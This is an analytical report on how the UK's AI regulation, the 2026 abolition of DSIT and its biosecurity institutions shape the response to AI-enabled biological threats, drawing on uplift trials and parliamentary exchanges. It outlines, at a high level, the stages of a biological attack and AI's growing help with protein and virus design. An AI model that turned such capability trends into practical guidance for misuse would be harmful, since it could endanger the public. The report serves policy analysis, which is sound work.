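# How the UK's AI strategy and technology regulation shape its response to AI-enabled biological threats

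## How AI changes biological risk, and how British government makes rules

An AI-enabled biological threat is harm from a pathogen or toxin that artificial intelligence made easier to plan, design, produce or release, whether the harm is deliberate or accidental. In the United Kingdom, such threats fall under both biological security and AI policy. The Cabinet Office, the ministry that coordinates government, leads on biological security under the Biological Security Strategy, a 2023 plan to make the country resilient to biological threats by 2030. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was responsible for AI policy from February 2023 until the government abolished the department in July 2026. AI strategy then moved to the Cabinet Office, and DSIT's science and innovation work moved to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST).

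### Natural, accidental and deliberate threats

The UK government's 2023 *UK Biological Security Strategy* covers outbreaks of infectious disease, antimicrobial resistance (microbes surviving the drugs that used to kill them), accidental releases of pathogens, and deliberate attacks. Outbreaks and resistance are natural threats, and dealing with them is the routine work of biological security. Nelson and colleagues at Oxford told a parliamentary inquiry into biosecurity in the 2017–19 Parliament that most new human infections come from animals, and that they are crossing over more often. An accidental threat is a pathogen escaping from a laboratory or factory, whatever the purpose of the work there. A deliberate threat requires a person, group or state that wants to do harm. The previous *UK Biological Security Strategy*, published in 2018, treated accidents and attacks as less likely than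 natural outbreaks.

AI affects each of these differently. It mostly helps against natural disease. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), an implementation report of 14 July, cites a University of Cambridge team that developed what ministers called the first entirely AI-designed vaccine. It also warns that AI and related technologies give more people the skills and knowledge for high-risk research at low cost. That raises the chance of accidents by well-meaning people and gives hostile states and groups new opportunities. Nearly all technology in this field is "dual-use", meaning that it is useful for both good and harmful ends.

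### Frontier models and biological AI tools

AI here covers two rather different kinds of software. One is frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as those behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Users can ask them in ordinary language to summarise a scientific literature, draw up a plan or suggest why an experiment failed.

A biological AI tool is a specialised model trained on biological data. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, Stanford University and Nvidia announced in February 2025, was trained on more than 128,000 genomes and can generate new genetic sequences. Both examples come from *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a 2025 paper by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think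 tank.

The distinction matters for policy because a handful of companies run most of the leading frontier models on their own computers, so they can refuse requests, keep records and close accounts. Most biological AI tools, however, are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters and nobody can recall them. CSIS counted the Evo series among the few such tools with any safeguards.

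The distinction between frontier models and biological AI tools is also becoming less clear. Biological AI tools have generally needed a specialist to run them, but RAND, an American research organisation, warns that AI agents (frontier models that carry out tasks as well as answering questions) may lower that barrier. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, tested seven agents and found that they could take the first steps in using such tools. It suggests that researchers next test whether the agents can then design anything useful.

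### From an idea to real harm

*Report launch*, by Nelson and Rose for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, breaks the path to an attack into stages and traces AI's effect on each, from malicious intention to deliberate release. Roughly, an attacker has to form a plan, choose or design a biological agent, obtain materials and equipment, produce the agent, check that it works, and release it.

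Frontier models mostly affect planning and the coaching a beginner needs when practical work goes wrong. Biological AI tools affect design, where the change has been large. Jason Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, reports in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026) that when state-of-the-art methods were used to design proteins that bind to a chosen target, about one design in a thousand worked in 2022 and about half did in 2025. A team that would once have expected to test around a thousand designs for each success can now expect to test two. This matters even if the best protein is no better than before, because a small group can now do work that used to be hopeless.

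Testing still happens in the physical world. Sundaram, a Cambridge researcher on biological risk, calls the move from computer to laboratory "a significant pinch point". A would-be attacker needs equipment and materials. Suppliers control some of these materials, including synthetic DNA, where checks on orders are one of the main defences. The attacker also needs tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing, often beside someone who already has it, and that is hard to convey in written instructions. Sundaram adds that automation may erode this obstacle too, since biologists have good reasons of their own to want standardised, robotic laboratories.

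Assessments of AI's effect on biological risk go out of date quickly. Sundaram cites a March 2025 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which concluded that existing tools could help design toxins and other biological molecules but could not modify or create pathogens. By October 2026, Kaelber was writing that AI tools let moderately skilled people change the properties of existing viruses. By then, a Stanford team had also reported using AI to design a synthetic virus of a type that infects bacteria, not people. Kaelber still holds that AI cannot invent a wholly new virus from scratch or remove the need for supplies.

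### The disagreement over the size of the risk

Much of the quarrel comes down to how far a lack of knowledge was ever the thing that stopped people.

People who think the barriers are falling fast can point to a long trend. CSIS notes that the American biological weapons programme of the Second World War employed around 4,500 people, while the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo completed many of the steps in the 1990s with fewer than two dozen technical members. Aum still failed, despite having millions of dollars, which suggests that substantial barriers remained. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), argues that capabilities once confined to state programmes are increasingly within reach of new actors, and attributes this to cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation as well as AI. In February 2025 OpenAI described its models as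 "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that July it applied stricter biological safeguards to a new agent as a precaution.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. One of their cases is a Norwegian extremist who managed complex chemical work to build a bomb. This is decent evidence that a determined person can acquire difficult bench skills, but weaker evidence about biology, because living material can fail in ways that chemicals don't.

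Others think laboratory work remains the main obstacle. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), accepts that AI speeds up learning but expects physical work with pathogens to remain necessary for the foreseeable future. She also points to a natural trade-off, in which viruses tend to be very lethal or very contagious but rarely both. Some biologists with experience of both AI and virus design are even more dismissive of the risk. Kaelber names Claus Wilke and David Bellamy among them and thinks their attitude breeds complacency.

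The best experimental support for this side comes from a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience work in a real laboratory for eight weeks in summer 2025. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that screen for dangerous requests switched off. Participants worked without human guidance on harmless tasks that together stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

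The trial measured uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI model than with ordinary resources such as the internet. There was no sign of uplift on the main outcome. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a large effect of AI in either direction. The ratio between the two success rates could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut success to a quarter or more than doubled it. The team had planned for far higher completion rates, and calculated afterwards that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. More of the AI group got through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks put the benefit at about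 1.4 times, with a range that still included no benefit. The trial may overstate what a real attacker could do, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and understate how much AI could help now, because the models are more than a year old.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with no laboratory work. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores, but the comparison was not quite fair because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that people had not yet learned to get the most out of them.

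These two results are broadly consistent. In 2025, AI was already giving beginners a great deal of knowledge, but little of it had turned into finished laboratory work. Neither study can show how long that gap will last. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that researchers can no longer learn much about a new model from many standard biology tasks, and that recent gains have come in the difficult tasks that experts think matter most for real-world risk.

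Evidence about actual misuse is thin and hard to interpret. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The company banned the accounts. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes the company's caution that the cases are evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude" but of dual-use research linked to states of concern. The paper also reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. The survey is a fair guide to opinion among security officials, but it doesn't measure the risk itself.

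Kaelber takes a position between the camps, and it has awkward consequences for policy. If the near-term danger is mostly altered versions of known viruses, the main defence is the ability to fight pandemics of known viruses, which a country needs anyway. If specialised design tools matter more than chatbots, restraining frontier models will do less against biological threats than against cyberattacks. Someone more worried about beginners would put more weight on chatbots.

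### The instruments, from weakest to strongest

British ministers can act on this kind of risk in several ways, which differ mainly in who has to comply and what happens to those who don't.

The weakest kind of rule is a voluntary agreement, in which each side promises to do something and either can walk away without a legal penalty. Governments make these agreements with each other and with companies. In the year to July 2026, the UK signed memorandums of understanding with the US and Japan that cover work against biological threats. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, first got pre-release access to models through voluntary agreements with companies. These agreements are quick to make and easy to update, but a company that doesn't sign one has no obligations under it.

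Guidance is a public statement of what the government considers good practice. For example, the government has published guidance for the main holders of British genomic data on how to protect that data. Ignoring guidance is not normally an offence in itself, but guidance can have some legal weight indirectly. Some Acts require public bodies to "have regard" to particular guidance, and a court may consider guidance when deciding whether someone took reasonable care.

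A funding condition is easier to enforce, because whoever accepts a public grant accepts its terms and can lose the money or have to repay it for breaking them. A university department that depends on public grants can hardly refuse these terms, but a company with private investors can ignore them.

Secondary legislation is law that ministers make under powers given to them by an Act of Parliament, usually in a document called a statutory instrument. It binds everyone within its scope. Parliament can reject many of these instruments but can almost never amend them, and a court can strike one down if the minister exceeded the power in the parent Act. Ministers can make secondary legislation quickly, but only where an existing Act grants a suitable power.

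An Act of Parliament is the strongest instrument. Both Houses normally have to pass it, and the monarch then gives assent. An Act can create criminal offences, set up a regulator or hand ministers new powers, and British courts cannot strike it down. It also takes months at best, and has to compete with everything else the government wants to pass. When people call for a policy to have a "statutory footing", they mean that an Act or secondary legislation should require it, so that somebody can enforce it. (The ranking is one of legal force, not of effect. A grant condition that a funder checks every year may well change more behaviour than a regulation that nobody inspects.)

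Several kinds of public body are involved. Departments, such as the Cabinet Office and DBIST, set policy, control budgets and prepare legislation under ministers who answer to Parliament. Agencies do specialised work on a department's behalf. For example, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) detects and responds to threats to public health, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) does research for the Ministry of Defence.

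A regulator enforces rules using powers from legislation. The Health and Safety Executive, for example, can inspect laboratories in Great Britain that handle dangerous pathogens, order them to stop work, and prosecute. AISI tests products but is not a regulator. It began in 2023 as a unit within DSIT, with no legal power to demand access to a model or block its release.

A select committee is a group of MPs, peers, or both, drawn from several parties. It takes evidence, questions ministers and officials, and publishes recommendations, to which the government normally replies within two months. It can make a minister explain in public why the government has not acted, but it cannot overrule the minister or change the law. One such committee, the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, ran the biosecurity inquiry that heard from Nelson and colleagues.

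## The technology department's approach to AI regulation, and its break-up in 2026

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) on 7 February 2023 by combining science and innovation from the department for business and energy with digital policy from the culture department. Dunlop's commentary for the Institute for Government, a think tank, *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, traces the ministry to Sunak's ambition to make Britain a "science and technology superpower" by 2030. Its main job was to promote economic growth. It took on work on the dangers of AI within months, but that work never took more than a small part of the budget.

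DSIT's remit kept changing. When Labour came to power in July 2024, it moved the Government Digital Service, which builds the state's websites and online services, from the Cabinet Office to DSIT. *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, an article from BCS, the professional body for computing, reports that an in-house AI team moved with it. Cyber security policy followed from the Cabinet Office in June 2025, according to a corporate report of 14 July 2026 (DSIT, 2026). The government broke up the department a week after publishing that report.

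### Where biology came into DSIT's work

DSIT's AI policy and AISI both had to do with pathogens, but most of the department's work did not. Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State, renamed the institute in February 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security". Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. His first example was the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons.

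DSIT was also responsible for policy on engineering biology, which means designing or altering living things to make medicines, fuels, food or materials. In December 2023 it published a national vision for the field and promised £2 billion over ten years. According to Cliffipedia's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, the brief of the science minister, Lord Vallance, covered engineering biology, the life sciences and the public agencies that fund research.

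DSIT's work on engineering biology included "responsible innovation", which means trying to identify the harm a line of research might do early enough to change course. The most concrete result was the department's October 2024 guidance on synthesis screening, which means checking who is ordering synthetic DNA or RNA, and which sequence, before supplying it.

The same ministers were therefore funding a technology's growth and trying to stop people misusing it. This arrangement created an obvious conflict, but it also had a practical advantage, because the officials who wrote the safety guidance worked in the department that knew the industry.

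### Five principles for existing regulators

DSIT set out its approach to regulating AI in March 2023, seven weeks after it opened, in a white paper called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. (A white paper is a statement of what a government intends to do. It has no legal force.)

Ministers reasoned that the risks of AI depend on how it is used. In the white paper's example, a chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop needs much lighter rules than a similar one that helps to diagnose patients. Ministers therefore decided to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. They gave the job to the regulators that already understood each use and did not create a new AI regulator.

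Those regulators were to apply five principles:

- **Safety, security and robustness:** AI systems should work safely and reliably throughout their life, and those responsible should keep assessing the risks.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability:** people should be able to find out when an organisation uses AI and, to a suitable degree, how the system reaches its decisions.
- **Fairness:** AI should not undermine people's legal rights, discriminate unfairly or distort markets.
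- **Accountability and governance:** it should be clear who answers for a system at each stage of its life.
- **Contestability and redress:** people whom an AI decision harms should have a way to challenge it.

Safety and security clearly cover biological misuse. Accountability might too, if it meant deciding who is responsible for a model's release. The other principles suit a different kind of harm, in which an organisation makes a decision about a person, such as by using a biased hiring tool or refusing credit without explanation. A right to contest decisions doesn't address biological misuse, because someone who gets a chatbot's help with a pathogen has no reason to contest the answer.

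The principles were not set out in law. Ministers asked regulators to follow them within their existing powers and said they expected to add a legal duty to "have due regard" to them when Parliament had time, but they never added it. In February 2024 the government offered £10 million to help regulators build expertise and asked the main ones, including the Health and Safety Executive, to publish their plans by the end of April. DSIT kept the task of watching for risks that fell between regulators, and set up a Central AI Risk Function to keep a register of them.

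Nor was there a general AI Act. Michelle Donelan, the first Secretary of State, told the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in late 2023 that she expected no AI Bill in that session of Parliament. Labour came to office the following year promising binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but had not passed any by the time DSIT closed. (The European Union went the other way. Its AI Act of 2024 puts duties directly on companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models.)

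Ministers of both parties defended the design in similar terms. In April 2026 an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Kanishka Narayan, then DSIT's junior minister for AI, replied that AI is a general-purpose technology and that the vast majority of systems should be regulated at the point of use (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). In another answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the government promised to legislate where needed, based on evidence of serious gaps.

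That is a sensible rule for most technologies. The first cases of a new harm are usually small, and a government that waits for them will write a better law. The rule works less well for biological threats, because the first case could be an epidemic. The government would then need evidence gathered before any harm occurs, mainly from testing models and from trials like the ones that Hong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues ran. Those trials showed that such evidence can be hard to interpret.

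### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

In January 2025 the government put more emphasis on economic growth when it published the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped organise Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, wrote the plan at ministers' request. The government agreed to take forward all 50 of his recommendations, most of which concerned computing power, data, skills and getting public services to use AI.

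*National Security* (Narayan, 2025), a written answer from September, listed the government's main commitments, including twenty times as much public computing capacity, a "sovereign AI unit" with up to £500 million to support British capability, and research through AISI. The government also promised a strategy on AI for science.

Clifford treated Britain's light regulation as an advantage worth protecting. He recommended that regulators report each year on how they had helped AI-driven innovation and growth in their sectors. He also recommended that the government keep supporting AISI and expand its research. But his plan treated safety mostly as a matter of research and testing, and regulators largely as bodies that might slow innovation. A regulator that must report every year on growth, with no similar duty to report on catastrophic misuse, will probably put its limited staff on growth.

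By May 2026 ministers were telling the Commons that they had delivered 75% of the plan. They gave that figure in reply to an MP who had asked where the AI Bill was, in an exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief. The figure measures the share of promises the government had kept and does not show whether the missing Bill mattered.

### Which regulator could have acted

If a general-purpose chatbot had given a member of the public real help towards making a dangerous pathogen in early 2026, and somebody had noticed before it caused any harm, who could have ordered the company to fix or withdraw the model?

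The Health and Safety Executive, seemingly the natural candidate to regulate AI-related biological risk, has powers over the people and premises that handle pathogens. Those powers don't cover an AI company that answers questions from a data centre, quite possibly in another country, because the company doesn't handle pathogens.

Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. Parliament designed the Act mainly for services where users share material with each other and for search engines, so a chatbot that talks to one person at a time could fall outside it, depending on its features. In the same May 2026 exchange, ministers pointed to new powers over unregulated chatbots. These powers would help most where an answer is itself illegal content, but much dual-use biology is lawful to publish, and advice on a failed experiment can help an attacker without breaking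 any content rule.

Other regulators' powers were even less applicable. The Information Commissioner's Office protects personal data, which the chatbot's answer would not contain. The medicines regulator covers software with a medical purpose, and a general assistant doesn't have one. The Competition and Markets Authority could perhaps have pursued the company for misleading customers about its product's safety, but that would have addressed the biosecurity problem only indirectly.

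The police could have arrested the user, because developing a biological weapon is a serious crime, and the arrest might well have prevented an attack. But it would not have changed the model, so other people could still have made the same request.

That leaves AISI, which could have tested the model, told the company what it found and advised on a remedy, but the company would have decided what to do. In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked whether AISI should have a statutory power to delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records the minister's reply that AISI had tested Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's most capable models, before their launch, and that the government had advised companies and regulators on the risks. The reply fairly described how useful voluntary co-operation can be, but it did not address the peer's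 question about a company that declines to co-operate.

Because the UK regulated AI at the point of use, no British regulator had a clear power over the model itself. A bank that uses AI to refuse loans is a licensed firm with its own regulator, but a private person who uses AI with bad intentions has no regulator, so only the criminal law applies.

The approach is still defensible, because a chatbot's advice does no harm until someone acts on it in a laboratory, and British law controls laboratories and dangerous pathogens. How well the 2023 design suits biology depends on how much the difficulty of laboratory work prevents misuse, a scientific question that was still open when ministers adopted it. Jetelina and others believe practical work remains the main obstacle, in which case the laboratory stage may be the right one to regulate. Brent and McKelvey argue that the need for tacit knowledge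 protects us less than safety assessors assume, and if they are right, rules at that stage are a poor safeguard to rely on.

Open-weight biological AI tools are even harder to regulate. Nobody can recall them once they are released, so any useful power would have to apply before release, which point-of-use regulation does not cover.

### The minister's answer on thresholds

Even if no regulator could act, ministers might have decided in advance how dangerous a model must be before the government stepped in. In a written question of 2 January 2026, they were asked whether the government had defined a threshold of dangerous capability in frontier models, including capabilities relating to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, that would trigger government action.

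Narayan replied on 14 January but did not answer yes or no. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) explained that DSIT's policy responsibility was to promote responsible AI innovation and uptake. The Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence managed the weapons risks between them, including defining thresholds for harm. He wrote that DSIT "does not set thresholds for dangerous capabilities" where another department is responsible for the risk. AISI's role was to research the risks, advise on technical remedies and give other departments evidence to act on.

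The answer was consistent with how the government handles risk. Three weeks earlier, Narayan (2025), in *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, had explained that a lead department owns and manages each risk in the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's classified list of the main dangers to the country. The Conservative government had taken the same approach. When an MP asked in February 2024 about deadlines for addressing the risks on DSIT's AI risk register, Bhatti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for DSIT that the whole of government was responsible for reducing these risks and that DSIT often did not lead the work.

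There are good reasons to keep it that way. The people who understand biological weapons work mostly in defence, security and health, so a technology ministry would be a strange place to decide how much help with a pathogen is too much. A government might also have a threshold but keep it secret, since publishing it could reveal to an adversary what the state watches for. Narayan's answer neither confirms nor rules out this possibility.

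The answer is still unsatisfactory. The usual rule is one lead department for each risk, and he named four. The department responsible for AI models was not among them, and it disclaimed responsibility for the threshold. AISI could measure what a model was able to do, but no published rule connected any result to a decision by a minister, so a company could not have found out which findings would prompt the government to intervene.

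Britain had also shown more interest in thresholds before. In May 2024 it co-hosted a summit in Seoul where ministers from more than two dozen countries agreed to work together on thresholds for severe AI risks, such as help with biological weapons. Leading AI companies promised at the same summit to set their own thresholds. Several have since done so, and OpenAI's precautionary safeguards of July 2025 came from such a scheme. The British government still had no public thresholds by January 2026.

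### The split of July 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and announced the break-up of DSIT the next day, as MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported. The government published the details on 22 July in a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*.

The Cabinet Office took AI strategy, the use of AI across the public sector, and AISI. Burnham created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which combines Number 10 with the core of the Cabinet Office. It contains a new AI Taskforce to drive overall strategy. Science and innovation joined business and trade in DBIST, which the government began abbreviating as BIST on 27 July. Telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service went to the culture department, which regained "Digital" in its name.

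The Cabinet Office did not take over all AI policy. In September ministers told the Commons science committee that it held overall AI strategy but that the business department kept some AI policy, including growth, innovation and infrastructure, according to MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026). *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reports that the Sovereign AI Unit also went to the business department.

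*Ministerial Appointments* (2026), the official list, shows that Liz Kendall, DSIT's last Secretary of State, and Lord Vallance both left the government. Narayan was promoted to Minister of State for AI, a joint role in the Cabinet Office and DBIST, and attends Cabinet without being a full member. Nobody on the list has the title of science minister.

| Area of work | Until July 2026 | Now | Ministers |
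|---|---|---|---|
| AI strategy | DSIT | Cabinet Office | Louise Haigh (head of department), Kanishka Narayan (AI) |
| AISI | DSIT | Cabinet Office | Haigh, Narayan |
| AI growth and infrastructure | DSIT | DBIST | Jonathan Reynolds (head of department), Narayan |
| Science and innovation | DSIT | DBIST | Reynolds |
| Engineering biology | DSIT | Probably DBIST | Reynolds, if so |
| Synthesis-screening policy | DSIT | Probably DBIST | Reynolds, if so |
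| Online safety | DSIT | Culture department | Lisa Nandy |
| Coordination of biological security | Cabinet Office | Cabinet Office | Haigh |

The two entries marked "probably" are inferences, because the fact sheet mentions neither engineering biology nor synthesis screening. Engineering biology was in the science minister's brief, and science went to DBIST. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) also cites Tom Loosemore, a co-founder of the Government Digital Service, as placing "frontier and emerging technologies" in the business department. Synthesis screening grew out of the engineering biology work, but it is also part of the Biological Security Strategy, which the Cabinet Office runs, so there is a case for placing it in either DBIST or the Cabinet Office.

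Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, wrote to all three departments in the summer to ask which teams were going where. Markson (2026), in *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*, reports that a list of destinations had reached the press but ministers would not confirm it, which left thousands of civil servants unsure where they would go. The three Secretaries of State replied jointly on 8 September, seven weeks after the announcement. A small number of policy areas and corporate functions had still not been assigned to a department, and ministers hoped to place them by the end of the month. Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, took this as an admission that the government had abolished a department before deciding where all of it should go.

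### The case for breaking up DSIT

The government mainly argued that technology is part of everything a government does, so a separate ministry for it makes little sense. Baroness Smith, who leads the House of Lords, said in the official statement that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy". Baroness Anderson, a Cabinet Office minister, promised peers "a more coherent, agile and effective government framework", and Reynolds argued on the radio that putting research beside business and trade would help British inventions reach the market. City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’* reports both defences.

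The break-up has some justification, because a small, new ministry has trouble getting the Home Office or the Ministry of Defence to act. Even Dunlop, who thinks the break-up was a mistake, accepts that DSIT at first struggled to influence other departments. The Cabinet Office's job is to coordinate departments, and it works next door to the prime minister.

DSIT also had critics who did not mind its break-up. Ball quotes Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director at the Institute for Government, who listed low morale, constant restructuring and slow progress on important policies among its failings. Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* (2026) reports that George Freeman, a former Conservative science minister who had complained about the department's concentration on AI, welcomed its end. Onwurah herself saw merit in the idea of embedding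 technology policy across government.

### The case against

Dunlop's objection is that DSIT could look at AI as a whole, next to the other new technologies and the infrastructure they all need, and that three departments with wider briefs cannot. The new AI minister has a foot in two of them, and neither runs the Government Digital Service. She also doubts that the Cabinet Office is as powerful a base as it sounds, because the Government Digital Service had struggled to transform public services from there. (Ball remembers the same history more kindly and credits the Cabinet Office's muscle for the service's early successes.)

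Dunlop writes that reorganising a department can also cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including lost productivity, new computer systems and raising salaries to match. DSIT had only just recovered from the disruption of being set up. One consultant told Ball that he had given up on getting anything done with the government before September or October. Saran reports that Lord Tarassenko warned the Lords of a 12-month delay and worried about AISI's momentum.

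Some of these critics had an interest in the outcome. TechUK and the Startup Coalition represent technology companies, which were losing a ministry whose purpose was to champion them. In a letter quoted in Times Higher Education's *DSIT's likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders*, the two groups called the abolition the "wrong change at the wrong time" and said it would slow work including AISI's. Wilson (2026), in *Breaking up the science department is a setback for Britain's AI ambitions*, has no such stake and is at least as scathing. He thinks prime ministers almost always overestimate what they gain by moving departments around.

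The best evidence on this side comes from the previous reorganisation. Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* reports that Onwurah's committee had already examined the Government Digital Service's move to DSIT in July 2024 and found that it had caused operational delays. Because this evidence comes from an actual move involving some of the same staff, it makes a period of delay after July 2026 likely. It doesn't show whether the new arrangement will be better once the delay is over, and both critics and defenders are guessing about that.

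### What the split means for biological risk

Most of the argument over DSIT was about growth, science funding and digital services. On biological risk, the balance of arguments looks somewhat better for the government.

AISI now belongs to the department that leads on biological security. In January Narayan said that thresholds for biological weapons were a matter for other departments, and he named four. Since July he has been a minister in one of them. The minister for AI now works in the same department as the people who measure what frontier models can do and those who coordinate the response to biological threats, which removes at least one excuse for having no threshold. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, works there as well as in the Home Office.

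AISI also seems to have got closer to the prime minister. In September Jade Leung became its vice-chair and, at the same time, security adviser to the AI Taskforce, as the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced. At the end of November its directors addressed Burnham directly in a published letter, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). (The web page that carries it still places AISI in DSIT, four months after the move.)

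The break-up hurts the biology side, because DSIT had frontier models, engineering biology and synthesis screening under one Secretary of State. If the last two are now in DBIST, responsibility is split roughly between frontier models and biological AI tools, just as AI agents are beginning to blur that distinction. An official worried about an agent that operates a protein-design tool would have to go to the Cabinet Office about the agent and probably to DBIST about the tool. If the worry is a consumer chatbot, the culture department would also be involved, because it now oversees Ofcom. DBIST's purpose is to build up British industry, so synthesis screening may conflict with its wish to avoid burdening young companies. DSIT faced the same conflict, but it also contained AISI, which could argue for screening.

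DBIST did gain one relevant power when the Investment Security Unit moved there from the Cabinet Office. The unit examines company takeovers for risks to national security, and its work covers both AI and synthetic biology. It can help stop hostile actors from gaining control of a sensitive company, but it has no power over what chatbots tell their users.

The reorganisation makes it more likely that the right people would hear about the dangerous chatbot quickly, but it gives none of them a new power to make the company act. On 4 September Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough. Later that month, Narayan (2026) wrote to another committee chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" and examining how its institutions and regulatory framework should respond. He returned to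 the subject in an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026).

Parliament's oversight has also become more scattered. Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) explains that, with DSIT gone, the science committee became the Science and Technology Committee again and its official remit shrank to the Government Office for Science, a small body that advises ministers. A separate committee under Byrne covers DBIST, and the Cabinet Office traditionally answers to a third, on public administration and the constitution. The science committee can still call witnesses, and on 15 September it heard six on the break-up, listed in the Science and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026). They came from think tanks, a start-up lobby and scientific bodies, and none came from an organisation that works mainly on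 biological security.

On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026), as Byrne's committee was then called, complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that AISI had not confirmed a meeting the committee had requested almost two months earlier. The reorganisation may not have caused the delay, since August is a slow month in Westminster. Narayan has since agreed to meet the committee, which also plans a hearing on trust and AI security.

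## How technology, security and health bodies divide the work

Responsibility for biological security was spread across government long before the break-up of DSIT. A dangerous pathogen can arrive through a sick traveller, a shipment of meat, a laboratory accident or an attack, and a different part of government knows most about each. The Biological Security Strategy is meant to get these bodies working to one plan, but it gave them no new legal powers, and departments mostly kept their existing responsibilities.

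### Four pillars and 15 outcomes

The UK government's 2023 strategy has four pillars: understanding, preventing, detecting and responding to biological risks. Ministers want to achieve 15 outcomes under these pillars by 2030. Some are fairly specific, such as being able to develop vaccines and treatments within 100 days, while others are closer to aspirations, such as being "a world leader in responsible innovation". Three "strategic enablers" support all four pillars: leadership and coordination, a strong science base, and work with other countries.

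Of the 15 outcomes, 13 have one lead body and two have more than one. The table shows the lead bodies that matter most for AI-enabled threats, as the UK government listed them on 14 July 2026, a week before Burnham announced the end of DSIT.

| Task | Lead on 14 July 2026 | Lead now |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible innovation | DSIT | Probably the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |
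| Preventing biological weapons | Counter Proliferation and Arms Control Centre | No announced change |
| Security of the border | Home Office | No announced change |
| Surveillance and diagnostic tests | UKHSA | No announced change |
| Microbial forensics | Ministry of Defence | No announced change |
| Biothreats Radar, data sharing, exercises, response plans and overall coordination | Cabinet Office | Cabinet Office, under a new minister |
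| Science base and life sciences | Health department, DSIT, Department for Business and Trade | Health department and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |

The Counter Proliferation and Arms Control Centre is a joint unit of officials from several departments, including the Ministry of Defence and the Foreign Office. Microbial forensics means working out where a pathogen came from and whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate.

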